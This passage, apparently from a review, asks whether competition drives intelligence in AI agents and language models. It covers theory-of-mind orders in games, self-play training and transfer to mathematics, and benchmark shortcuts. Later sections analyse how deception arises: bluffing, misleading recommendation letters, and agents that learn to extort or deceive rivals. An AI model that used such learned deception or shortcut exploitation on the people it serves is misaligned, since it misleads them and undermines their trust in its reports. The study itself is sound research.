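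The screen test is not conclusive, because the agent might have learned a simple rule such as "rivals behind screens go to the old box". In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) describe the same dispute over animals, in which critics argue that animals that seem to understand what others know may have learned the behaviour from experience. Such a rule is a less likely explanation if the agent also succeeds when the rival's view is blocked in ways the agent has never encountered.

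Researchers can also examine the activity inside an agent's network, which they can't easily do with a chimpanzee's brain. In probing, they train a simple classifier on that activity to predict a fact, such as whether the rival knows where the food is. If the classifier succeeds on new cases, the network contains that information. The agent may still not use it, so researchers also need to alter the activity and check whether the agent's choice changes.

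### How much each order of theory of mind gains

Theory of mind means attributing beliefs and desires to others. "She believes X" is first-order, "she believes that I believe X" is second-order, and so on indefinitely. To test the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, De Weerd and colleagues measured how much each further order helps in competition. They programmed agents with every order from zero to four and had them play four zero-sum games against opponents one order lower.

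A zero-order agent predicts its opponent's next move only from the opponent's past moves. A higher-order agent also puts itself in the opponent's place and works out what it would do. Suppose both players in a series of rock-paper-scissors games have mostly played paper. The highest order of reasoning available to each agent would then suggest the following move.

| Order | Predicted move of the opponent | Reason for the prediction | Agent's move |
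|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Paper | The opponent has mostly played paper | Scissors |
| 1 | Scissors | The opponent expects the agent to repeat paper | Rock |
| 2 | Rock | The opponent expects the agent to play scissors against its usual paper | Paper |
| 3 | Paper | The opponent expects the agent to play rock, as a first-order agent would | Scissors |

No agent knows its opponent's order in advance, so each makes a prediction at every order it can use and learns which to trust. Suppose a first-order agent estimates from past play that its opponent has a 50 per cent chance of playing rock, 30 per cent paper and 20 per cent scissors. Its first-order reasoning predicts paper, and its confidence in that reasoning is 0.9. The agent multiplies each probability by 0.1 and adds 0.9 to paper, which gives 5, 93 and 2 per cent. It then plays scissors, whereas a zero-order agent with the same estimates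 would play paper.

After each round, the agent changes its confidence *c* to λ + (1 − λ)*c* if the prediction was right, or to (1 − λ)*c* if it was wrong. The agent's learning speed, λ, is between 0 and 1. With a learning speed of 0.6, a confidence of 0.9 rises to 0.96 or falls to 0.36. An agent does not gain confidence in a higher order when a lower one made the same correct prediction, which keeps it from overestimating its opponent.

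In rock-paper-scissors, first-order agents beat zero-order opponents on average at almost any learning speed above 0.1, and won nearly every round when both sides learned fast. Second-order agents did almost as well against first-order ones. Third-order agents only narrowly beat second-order ones. When fourth-order agents played third-order agents, the faster learner usually won.

The small number of moves might have caused this decline, since in the table third-order reasoning leads to the same move as zero-order reasoning. De Weerd and colleagues therefore tried a version with five moves, but third-order reasoning still added little. In another five-move version, where every move lost to two others, opponents were harder to predict and theory of mind generally helped less.

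The fourth game, Limited Bidding, requires planning. Each player has five tokens, worth 1 to 5, and plays one per round. The higher token wins the round. Scores range from −1 to 1. Second-order agents playing first-order opponents scored on average 0.13 less than first-order agents playing zero-order opponents. Third-order agents averaged more than 0.1 only against opponents that did not learn, and the fourth order gave no advantage.

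De Weerd and colleagues attribute the limit to how a second-order agent responds to a third-order one. Both agents gain confidence in first-order predictions, then in second-order ones. Once the third-order agent starts playing like a second-order agent, all of the second-order agent's predictions fail, so it loses confidence in them and returns to zero-order play. When the third-order agent adjusts to exploit this, the second-order agent's predictions start working again, and it changes its play once more. These constant changes make it hard to predict, which protects it from a more sophisticated opponent that it cannot model.

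*Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014), by de Weerd and colleagues, reports a similar limit in a negotiation that was not zero-sum. First-order theory of mind helped agents offer better trades, and second-order agents did better still, but returns again diminished above the second order.

These results support a modest version of the Machiavellian hypothesis. Competition can reward an agent for reasoning about what its rival believes, and even about what the rival believes about the agent. But the scores did not include a penalty for the extra computation, which uses energy in a real brain. Selection would therefore be unlikely to favour third-order reasoning in games like these, and even less likely to favour fourth-order reasoning.

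Memory is also a serious alternative to theory of mind. In further experiments on rock-paper-scissors, agents seemed to gain more from remembering an opponent's past behaviour than from representing its mental states. Theory of mind appeared to give an advantage beyond memory only in more complex games such as Limited Bidding. This fits Byrne's view that good memory and fast learning can support most social complexity in animals.

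The games also give no way to tell whether an agent models its opponent's beliefs or only its opponent's behaviour, because both players see every move. A rule such as "this opponent plays whatever beats my usual move" gives the same prediction as first-order theory of mind. The predictions would differ only if one player had missed something that the other saw.

### An arms race between deceivers and investigators

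In Sarkadi's Evolutionary Deception Game, introduced in *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023), some agents deceive and others investigate deception. Agents in both roles can have different levels of theory of mind. The game applies selection to a whole society of agents instead of comparing them in pairs, and the more successful strategies come to dominate.

Moving up a level affects deceivers and investigators differently. Investigators must be one level above the deceivers to dominate them. When one side gains an advantage, the other has a reason to go a level higher, which creates a cycle.

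*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024) describes a property of recursive models that helps explain this requirement. An agent is formally incapable of correctly inferring the intentions of one that reasons more deeply. In models like de Weerd and colleagues', an agent's deepest prediction also assumes that its opponent reasons one order below it. An investigator at the same level as a deceiver would therefore underestimate it, but one a level higher would model it correctly.

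De Weerd and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that such a race would continue for long. Their second-order agents could not model third-order opponents, yet lost only narrowly because their failed predictions made their behaviour erratic and hard to predict. An extra level may matter more to an investigator, who has to judge somebody else correctly and can't succeed just by being unpredictable.

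Social learning and population size also affect which strategies dominate in Sarkadi's game, and both probably matter in any model of this type. When agents copy successful neighbours, a good strategy spreads quickly, but its rivals may disappear before conditions change in their favour. In a small population, a strategy can disappear by chance alone. A society could therefore lose its deeper investigators while deceivers are scarce and have none left when more sophisticated deceivers arrive.

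This is evidence about selection among levels of theory of mind, not about where the levels come from, because Sarkadi built them into the game, just as de Weerd and colleagues built theirs into their agents. *Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind* also starts with agents that already have recursive theory of mind. In its game, a buyer's actions reveal its preferences to a seller. Reinforcement learning then leads buyers to make their actions less informative and sellers to distrust them.

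### What researchers have found inside trained networks

To learn whether competition can lead agents to model one another, researchers have to examine agents that started without such models. Jaderberg and colleagues did this with their Capture the Flag agents, which had learned by playing with and against one another. They trained simple classifiers to predict yes-or-no facts about the game from the activity of an agent's network, such as whether the agent had the flag or had seen its teammate recently. The classifiers could predict many of these facts, and some individual units responded to particular events, such as an opponent taking the agent's flag.

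The agents had therefore learned to keep track of other players, including some they could no longer see. Nobody had rewarded them for doing so, which is good evidence that they learned it from playing the game. But the probes concerned the state of the game, such as who had a flag. An agent can represent that an opponent has its flag without representing what the opponent knows or expects. Testing whether agents represent an opponent's beliefs would require cases in which the opponent was wrong.

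Other researchers have trained networks to represent beliefs directly. In *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021) gave agents additional models of hidden information and of other agents' beliefs about it. These agents outperformed agents with equally large networks but no such models, and higher-order models helped more than lower-order ones. This suggests that estimates of beliefs are useful to a learning agent, but it does not show that agents would acquire them through competition, because a separate training objective produced them.

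The clearest demonstration of sensitivity to beliefs comes from a network that did not compete. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained an observer network to watch many different agents move around small grid worlds and predict what each would do next. One part summarised an agent's behaviour in past episodes, and another summarised the current episode so far. The observer could then adjust its predictions to an unfamiliar agent after watching it briefly.

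Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested the observer on agents that could see only nearby squares. While an agent was on its way to one goal, they moved the object it would want next, sometimes within its view and sometimes outside it. The observer learned to predict that the agent would still head for the old location if it had not seen the move. This test is close to the one with the screen.

The observer's success shows that an ordinary neural network can learn to predict behaviour that results from a false belief. But the observer was trained to predict accurately, whereas a competitor is trained to win, so it will learn to predict its rivals only if doing so improves its score and no simpler strategy works as well.

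### Estimating an opponent's policy during play

Variety among opponents can make simple habits fail. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent. In the other half, its opponent followed a table of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The researchers drew these probabilities at random, so opponents varied widely.

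The agent was never told whom it was playing, but its network could use the full history of the episode to choose each move. This type of adaptation, in which the agent's behaviour changes during the episode while its network's weights stay the same, is called in-context learning.

Weis and colleagues first examined an agent that had trained only against the random tables. When it met fixed strategies, it quickly moved towards the best response to each one within a single episode. Since the best response to an opponent that always cooperates differs from the best response to one that retaliates, the agent must have been using the history to distinguish between opponents.

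The ability also made the agent exploitable. When the researchers froze the agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it, steering it into cooperating on terms that gave the new agent the larger share. But when two such extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more. Agents that trained against the full mixture of opponents also ended up cooperating.

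Agents settled on mutual defection when the training changed in either of two ways. In one, they received the opponent's five probabilities at the start, or a marker identifying it as another learner, so they no longer had to infer what kind of opponent they faced. In the other, they trained only against another learning agent. These comparisons support Weis and colleagues' explanation that agents learn to adapt because they have to identify varied opponents, and that this adaptation leads to cooperation.

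One of the two algorithms explicitly trained its network to predict the whole interaction, including the opponent's moves, after pretraining on games between random tables, so reward alone may not have produced the opponent model in every run. The other algorithm, a standard actor-critic method, has no such prediction step and gave similar results.

This is the best evidence here that agents can learn to estimate how a particular opponent behaves, but it is not evidence that they attribute beliefs to that opponent. The five probabilities completely describe a table-driven opponent, so agents have nothing else to infer about it. A learning opponent has a more complicated internal state, but Weis and colleagues did not test whether agents represented it, and both players could see every move. Their agents also played a mixed-motive game, in which cooperation can benefit both players, so a similar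 process in a zero-sum game need not lead to cooperation.

### Language models and questions about false beliefs

Language models seem simpler to test because they can answer questions about beliefs in words. A typical question describes someone who leaves a room before another person moves an object, then asks where the first person will look for it. Researchers have tried to teach this skill through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model earns reward when its final answer matches the correct one. This work shows that a model can easily score well without tracking anyone's beliefs, but it doesn't show what competition teaches because the models have no opponents.

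Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained seven versions of a model with 7 billion parameters, one on each combination of three question sets. Training worked well on familiar kinds of question. It raised accuracy from 27 to 91.5 per cent on FANToM, a set about conversations that people join and leave. On OpenToM, which they kept out of training, the seven trained versions scored between 56.9 and 61.8 per cent, while the untrained model scored 59.2.

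The skill did not transfer even to a different form of question. During training, the model answered yes-or-no questions about what people in the FANToM conversations believed. Sarangi and Salam then used the same kind of conversation but asked for a list of everyone who knew a certain fact. The model trained only on FANToM scored 40.9 per cent, slightly below the untrained model's 43 per cent. Being able to work out who knew what should have helped with both forms.

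Results on Hi-ToM, a set of stories built from templates, were stranger. Its questions go up to fourth-order beliefs, such as "A thinks that B thinks that C thinks that D thinks". The table shows accuracy after different kinds of training.

| Orders used in training | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First only | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
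| Fourth only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First to third | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

A model that had never trained on fourth-order questions scored higher on them than on any other kind, although they should be the hardest. Training only on fourth-order questions nearly halved accuracy on the simplest ones. Sarangi and Salam concluded that the model was exploiting patterns in the stories.

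In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) identified such a pattern in Hi-ToM. The answer is nearly always the object's location when the outermost person in the chain (A, in the example) left the scene. Following this rule gives the correct answer to 95 per cent of questions, and to 99 per cent of third- and fourth-order questions, without any reasoning about the people in between. Four of the eight question sets they examined had serious shortcuts, including all three that Sarangi and Salam used for training.

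An earlier paper, *TOM-RL* (2025), reported that a 7-billion-parameter model scored 84.5 per cent on Hi-ToM after reinforcement learning and also handled unfamiliar questions. That score is poor evidence of theory of mind, because a one-line rule scores higher on Hi-ToM.

Zhong and colleagues then trained a model of the same size on four sets in which they had found no shortcuts. On OpenToM, it scored 46.4 per cent before training and 89.1 per cent after reinforcement learning with written reasoning. Training on correct answers alone gave 83.1 per cent, and reinforcement learning without written reasoning gave 78.7 per cent. Zhong and colleagues also report better generalisation to unfamiliar settings. So the failures that Sarangi and Salam found may have come partly from their training data rather than from a general inability of small models to learn the skill. But the OpenToM score isn't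 enough to establish this, because Zhong and colleagues' model had trained on OpenToM, which Sarangi and Salam used only as a test.

Sarangi and Salam kept their main conclusion in the published version, *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (2026). They added that performance on some unfamiliar tests improved, but at unpredictable points in training, and that these gains did not extend to other unfamiliar tests. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) suggests a middle position, hypothesizing that this kind of training makes models apply existing abilities more reliably without giving them new ways to reason.

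To outwit a rival, an agent must also use what it infers about the rival's beliefs to predict the rival's actions. Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, note that a language model may correctly infer what someone believes but fail to use this when predicting what they will do. The researchers trained models to write short if-then rules linking what a person perceives to how they act. This improved results on four question sets more than ordinary written reasoning did, and rules from the larger models also helped a different model, GPT-4o mini. The gain suggests that some errors arise in the step from inferring a belief to predicting an action.

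## Whether skill gained in competition carries over to other tasks

An agent may learn to predict its rivals well in one game and still be useless at other tasks. Such an agent would not be enough to support the broader version of the Machiavellian hypothesis, which concerns general intelligence. The hide-and-seek agents gained little on tasks outside their game. Language models trained on competitive games have done better, at least on the mathematics and reasoning tests that researchers mostly use to measure transfer.

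Suppose a language model scores 40 per cent on a mathematics test, plays thousands of games of poker against itself, and then scores 50. Poker may have improved its reasoning, but the test questions may also have appeared in its earlier training. A fair test therefore uses held-out tasks, which appeared nowhere in training. Any rewarded practice might have raised the score just as much, so researchers also need to train a second copy of the model for equally long without an opponent. The improvement could also be luck. AIME, an American mathematics competition often used to test models, has only 30 questions a year, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Researchers need to repeat the training several times to see how much the results vary.

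### Learning from poker, tic-tac-toe and negotiation

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on three zero-sum text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. In Kuhn poker, the deck has only a jack, a queen and a king, and each player gets one card and can bet or pass. In Simple Negotiation, two players trade resources that they value differently. One model played both sides and received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

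The two sides often have unequal chances, so the algorithm keeps a running average of the results for each role in each game and subtracts it from every new result in that role. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4, a draw counts as −0.4 for that player and 0.4 for the second player. When trained by competition without this adjustment, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its accuracy in mathematics fell from 35 to 12 per cent.

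Liu and colleagues tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems and two sets of general questions, none used in training. The table shows average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model not yet trained to follow instructions.

| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Kuhn poker against a fixed Mistral model | 29.6 |
| Kuhn poker against a fixed Gemini model | 33.4 |
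| Imitating a larger model's play in all three games | 39.7 |
| Self-play in Kuhn poker | 43.4 |
| Self-play in all three games | 44.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems | 46.0 |

Over three training runs, self-play in all three games averaged 44.5 ± 0.5 and imitation averaged 39.6 ± 0.4, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Doubling the number of games used for imitation, from about 25,000, didn't help.

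These comparisons still don't isolate competition. Imitation involves no reward, so its lower score may reflect a general advantage of reinforcement learning. The fixed Mistral and Gemini models are also opponents, so those rows show only that a learning opponent worked better than a fixed one. Early in training, the model won no games against Gemini and so had few successes to learn from. Later it won 62.5 per cent, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the model exploiting Gemini's fixed habits.

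The last row comes closest to a baseline without competition. Solving mathematics problems alone, with a program checking the answers, raised the average by 12.0 points, compared with 10.5 for self-play. The games came impressively close, given that the mathematics problems resemble the tests far more than poker does. The two kinds of training seem to teach much the same thing. When Liu and colleagues trained the model on mathematics and then on games, it scored 47.9, a gain of 13.9 points, whereas two independent gains would have added up to 22.5. Some of the shortfall may be because high scores are harder to raise.

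To find out what carried over, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for patterns of reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions from the model they trained. Late in training, that model worked through separate cases in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 per cent of the games but only 28 per cent of the solutions, perhaps because few of the problems involved probability. The model used both methods in poker and mathematics, but these figures don't establish that it learned them from poker.

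Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, ran the official SPIRAL code on the same base model but did not reproduce the improvement. The trained model scored 45 per cent on AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems, while the untrained model scored 50. That is a difference of only two answers, but Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4 to 61.6. Feng and colleagues argue that rewarding only wins and losses also reinforces rules of thumb such as "King beats Queen", which are useless elsewhere. In their own method, GPT-4 rates how abstract and adaptive the reasoning is, and training gives more weight to games with better ratings. A model trained this way scored 60 per cent on AMC-23, but its improvement over SPIRAL came from GPT-4's ratings, not from stronger competition.

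### A cooperative game for comparison

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, included a cooperative game in their training, which makes their results more useful for separating the effects of competition from those of practice. They used self-play to train Qwen3-4B, which could already reason well, on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Mini Hanabi. In Mini Hanabi, two players see each other's cards but not their own, give a limited number of hints, and share one score. Some copies of the model trained on a single game and others on all three.

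The researchers then tested each model on mathematics and general questions in three settings: working alone, debating with copies of itself that criticised one another's answers, and cooperating with copies on a solution. The table shows how many points each kind of training added to the average score.

| Training game | Alone | Debating | Cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 2.80 | 2.56 | 1.01 |
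| Kuhn poker | 0.64 | 2.09 | 2.40 |
| Mini Hanabi | 1.31 | 1.25 | 2.40 |
| All three | 2.05 | 3.51 | 3.01 |

A model trained only to cooperate improved in every setting. It gained less than both competitively trained models in debates, but did better than the poker model when working alone and equalled it when cooperating. The differences are a point or two, and Yuan and colleagues give no error margins for them, so the ranking of the games may not be reliable. Still, nothing in these results suggests that games must involve a rival to improve a model's performance on other tasks.

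Yuan and colleagues also used the same algorithm to train a model on only the two competitive games. It nearly matched the model trained on all three games in debates (75.24 against 75.96) but fell further behind in cooperation (80.34 against 82.15). This gives some support to the narrower claim that models learn habits suited to the kind of interaction they practise. An analysis of the debates on one set of science questions also gives this claim some support. After training on all three games, failures such as ignoring another participant's input or drifting off the task fell by more than formatting errors and similar faults did.

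The models also improved at more complex games they had not trained on, such as Connect Four and Leduc poker. This improvement depended on self-play. A model that practised tic-tac-toe against a fixed search program became better at tic-tac-toe than the self-play model, but worse at Connect Four. A model that practised Kuhn poker against a fixed equilibrium strategy scored zero in every other game. It lost every game of tic-tac-toe, even when it played first against the weaker of two search programs. A failure this complete looks more like a lost ability to produce legal moves than poor strategy, since an invalid answer loses the game immediately.

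### Did competition create the ability or release it?

The main objection to these results is that a language model may already have the ability that training appears to give it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so the model cannot have learned any mathematics from it.

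Researchers disagree about what causes the gains. One explanation is that clipping, which limits how far a single update can change the policy, may favour answers the model already tends to give. This model often reasons by writing code, which works well on such problems. Another is that the model remembers the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. A third is that the gains depend on how strong the model was to begin with, and that clipping has too small an effect to explain them.

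*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests how random rewards could help a model. Its experiments replaced the mathematics questions with random strings of text and rewarded the answers at random. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper proposes that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour the model already has, which some of the random updates then happen to reinforce.

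Liu and colleagues argue that their own controls rule out this kind of effect, because a model that trained against an opponent making random moves got worse. But a good player still wins more often than a bad one against such an opponent, so the reward still depends on how well the model plays. A direct test of the objection would have to keep the self-play games the same and decide the winner by coin toss. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues report such a test.

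Some SPIRAL results count against the objection. Random rewards helped Llama models little or not at all, whereas self-play raised the average score of Octothinker-8B-Base, which is not a Qwen model, by 8.0 points. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, where self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 6.2 to 13.3. Game results probably gave the models useful information that random rewards would not.

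Other results suggest that the models already had much of the ability before self-play. Self-play added about 10 points to the scores of the two Qwen base models, but only 2.0 to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.4 to a DeepSeek model that had already trained on reasoning problems. If the games taught a new skill, models with earlier training would probably have gained more than this, although they may have had less room to improve.

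The base model's results in games also suggest that it had to learn how to give a valid answer, which is more basic than strategy. Before training, its games lasted 1.69 moves on average. Tic-tac-toe takes at least five moves to win, so many games must have ended because the model broke the rules or the required format. In Pig Dice, where players decide whether to keep rolling a die or bank their points, it won 0.2 per cent of games against Gemini. After training on tic-tac-toe alone, it won 97.6 per cent. That training teaches a model to give valid answers, though it teaches nothing about dice. An instruction-tuned model with no game training also won 97.6 per cent at Pig Dice. It averaged 57.6 per cent over six games, close to the 59.5 per cent of the model trained on three of them. Some of the improvement on mathematics tests may have the same cause, because a correct solution scores nothing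 if the model fails to state its answer properly.

### XLand and the effect of variety

A language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing before its first game, so it can't show whether competition produces general ability. DeepMind's XLand comes closer to testing this, because its agents learned without human demonstrations. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand as a simulated 3D environment with a vast range of generated worlds and multiplayer games. DeepMind trained successive populations of agents, and each new population learned partly by imitating the best agent from the previous one. The researchers judged agents by the distribution of their scores across held-out tasks, so a few excellent results could not make up for many failures.

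The final agents showed some competence on most of the held-out tasks and failed completely on only a small percentage, which were impossible for humans too. This transfer is much broader than that from hide-and-seek, but the new tasks came from the same space of worlds and games, so they did not test transfer to anything like mathematics. XLand also combined other players with an enormous variety of tasks, and practising thousands of different tasks may prepare an agent for a new one whether or not they involve rivals.

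More recent work has applied the same idea to language models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, had one model write new zero-sum games and another write its own version of each from the same rules. They rejected a game if the two versions ever produced different outcomes. This process expanded the three SPIRAL games to 29 families. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model's play, then trained it by self-play. They report that transfer to 13 reasoning tests increased with the number of families.

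### How much comes from competition

In the GameSmith experiments, Li and colleagues also tested training on non-game reasoning, using the same amount of data from the same larger model. The untrained model averaged 45.5 on the 13 tests. Imitating reasoning from the three SPIRAL games raised the average to 60.6, and imitating non-game reasoning raised it to 60.8. Imitating reasoning from the wider range of games raised it to 62.5, and subsequent self-play raised that to 64.9. The model's own experience of competing therefore accounts for at most 2.4 of the 19.4 points gained, and further rewarded practice of another kind might have produced some of that gain.

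Reinforcement learning without games produces similar gains. In Absolute Zero, a model writes programming tasks and learns from solving them, with a computer checking the solutions. *R-Diverse* (2026) lists an average mathematics score of 46.42 for this method and 47.00 for SPIRAL, both starting from a base model that scored 42.58. Absolute Zero's gain, made without an opponent, was therefore 87 per cent of SPIRAL's.

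Skill gained in games that are more social does not necessarily carry over better to other tasks. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) trained a system on six games, including Diplomacy, in which seven players make and break alliances, and Avalon, in which some players hide their allegiance. These two are much closer to primate politics than tic-tac-toe is, yet the system scored 1.8 points lower than its starting model on MATH-500 and 0.8 points lower on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This is only weak evidence against transfer, because the other four games were single-player and the method was not designed to improve mathematics.

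Most of the benefit in these experiments seems to come from practising multi-step reasoning with a reliable reward or a good example to learn from. Competition is a convenient way to get this practice, because it needs no collection of problems and the opponent improves along with the learner. It may also raise scores by a point or two beyond what other training would achieve. These results are compatible with social competition having been an important source of practice for primates, which had no prepared problems to work on, but they give little support to the idea that outwitting rivals is especially good at producing general intelligence.

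## How deception arises when it pays

Several of the language models trained on games were trained on Kuhn poker, where a player does better by sometimes betting on a losing card. Such a bet is functional deception, since it can mislead the opponent to the bettor's benefit. In simple forms of poker, one can calculate exactly how often a player should bluff without knowing anything about the opponent's mind.

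### Bluffing without a model of the opponent

Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, analyse a final round of betting between two players. The bettor holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and only the bettor knows which. The pot contains *P*. The bettor can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or bet *B*. After a bet, the opponent either folds and gives up the pot, or calls by matching the bet.

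The bettor should always bet with an unbeatable hand. If the bettor never bluffed, the opponent could safely fold to every bet. If the bettor bluffed with every worthless hand, and most hands were worthless, the opponent would profit by calling every time. In equilibrium, the bettor therefore bluffs with some worthless hands but not all of them.

Suppose a fraction *x* of bets are bluffs. A call wins *P* + *B* against a bluff and loses *B* against an unbeatable hand, while a fold wins and loses nothing more. The opponent has no reason to prefer either when

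*x*(*P* + *B*) = (1 − *x*)*B*, which gives *x* = *B*/(*P* + 2*B*).

Now suppose the opponent calls with probability *y*. A bluff wins *P* if the opponent folds and loses *B* if the opponent calls, and checking a worthless hand earns nothing. The bettor has no reason to prefer either when

(1 − *y*)*P* = *yB*, which gives *y* = *P*/(*P* + *B*).

If the pot and the bet are both 1, a third of bets are bluffs and the opponent calls half the time. These figures hold only if the bettor has enough worthless hands to bluff with. At these stakes, if the bettor has an unbeatable hand more than two thirds of the time, the bettor should bet every hand and the opponent should always fold.

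Suppose the bettor gets an unbeatable hand in 30 deals out of 120. The bettor should bet all 30 and bluff with 15 of the 90 worthless hands, or one in six. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives the same figure for this case. Bluffing raises the bettor's average winnings from 0.25 to 0.375 per deal. The gain comes from the unbeatable hands, because the opponent now calls half of those bets. The bluffs themselves earn nothing on average, since each is equally likely to win 1 or lose 1.

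Bluffing is poor evidence that an agent models its rivals. Neither formula includes the opponent's beliefs, and a machine that bet one worthless hand in six at random would play this game perfectly without representing the opponent at all. It would only have to make its bluffs look like its other bets, because Ferguson and Ferguson warn that an opponent may be able to exploit a bettor whose bet size depends on the hand.

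### How programs learn to bluff

Many poker programs learned these mixtures by regret minimisation. A program's regret for an action is how much more that action would have earned than what the program did. The program adds up the regrets for each action over many hands and then chooses actions with higher totals more often. Its regret for bluffing rises when it checks a worthless hand and the opponent would have folded to a bet, and its regret for checking rises when the opponent calls its bluff. In a two-player zero-sum game, the program's average strategy over the whole of training approaches a Nash equilibrium, although its behaviour may swing back and forth along the way.

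Counterfactual regret minimisation applies this procedure separately at every point in the game where a player makes a decision, using only what that player can see. In *Deception in Social Learning*, a review of research on multi-agent learning, Chelărescu (2021) reports that the method has been very successful in two-player and multi-player games. The poker program Libratus used a form of it to beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals at the six-player game in 2019.

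Reinforcement learning can reach a similar mixture through reward alone, but it can also cycle between bluffing too often and too rarely. Training against a range of old opponents is one way to stop this. DeepMind's DeepNash, published in 2022, used another method to learn Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the ranks of their opponent's pieces. Its training adjusted the rewards to discourage the policy from moving far from a reference policy, let learning settle, then updated the reference and repeated the process. DeepNash reached the top three on an online platform for human players. It sometimes chased a strong piece with a weak one, as if the weak one outranked it, although nobody had rewarded it specifically for bluffing.

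### How many false signals a listener will tolerate

In the poker example, the opponent keeps calling and folding because a bet still carries some information. If a signal is always false, it carries no information or listeners can infer the opposite, so they soon have no reason to act on it as the sender wants.

A standard example in economics shows where the limit lies. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which a professor writes recommendation letters for students, a third of whom are strong. An employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one. The professor gains 1 when the employer hires any student, strong or weak.

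If the professor recommends only the strong students, the employer hires them all, which is a third of the class. The employer would lose an average of a third of a point per hire if the professor recommended everyone, and so would ignore the letters and hire nobody. The professor does best by recommending all the strong students and just under half of the weak ones. Slightly more than half the letters are then true, so the employer still gains on average by hiring the recommended students, and nearly two thirds of the class get jobs.

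This assumes that the employer knows how often the professor lies and that the professor can't secretly lie more. Li and colleagues also had language models play the game repeatedly. In those games, frequent lying provoked retaliation, and the sender settled on lying relatively rarely.

More generally, if acting on a true signal gains a listener *G* and acting on a false one loses *L*, the listener should keep responding as long as the share of false signals is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). When *G* and *L* are similar, deceivers depend on mostly honest signalling, as people often say. But if ignoring a true alarm could be fatal and a needless escape does little harm, an animal may do well to respond, and so remain open to deception, even when far more than half of alarms are false.

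### Cooperation gives deceivers someone to exploit

*Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) models a population in which pairs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by *c* and raises the partner's by *b*. Conditional cooperators try to help only other cooperators. Honest defectors never help and don't hide it. Tactical deceivers never help either, but they give up *d* of their payoff to conceal this, for example by defecting only when nobody is watching.

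Conditional cooperators mistakenly help honest defectors in a proportion *s* of interactions. Deceivers conceal their defection, which fools cooperators with probability *q*, so deceivers get help in a proportion *q* + *s* − *qs* of interactions. In their examples, McNally and Jackson set the benefit of receiving help (*b*) at 1.5, the payoff lost by giving it (*c*) at 0.5, and *s* at 0.2. If *q* is 0.8, a deceiver gets help 84 per cent of the time. In a population of cooperators, who earn 1 each, a lone deceiver earns 1.26 − *d*, where *d* is the payoff lost to concealment. Deceivers therefore spread if *d* is less than 0.26.

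With a fixed *q*, the deceivers' success doesn't last. Once they have replaced the cooperators, they have nobody left to exploit, but concealment still lowers their payoff. Honest defectors avoid that loss and take over. If *q* is fixed at only 0.5, a lone deceiver earns less than a cooperator, so deception can't spread.

Deceivers and cooperators can coexist if deception works less well as it spreads. McNally and Jackson set *q* equal to the share of the population that does not deceive, so deceivers nearly always escape notice when they are rare but seldom do when they are common. With *d* = 0.2, their equations give a stable population of about 68 per cent cooperators and 32 per cent deceivers. Everyone then earns about 0.56 per round, compared with 1 if all cooperated.

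The stable mixture depends on an assumption about how quickly cooperators get better at spotting deceit. McNally and Jackson think they could improve through learning, but the model does not include learning. Its strategies are fixed, so it can show that deception benefits the deceiver, but not that deceivers become more intelligent. The model does support the view of Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues that cooperation creates the opportunity for strategic cheating.

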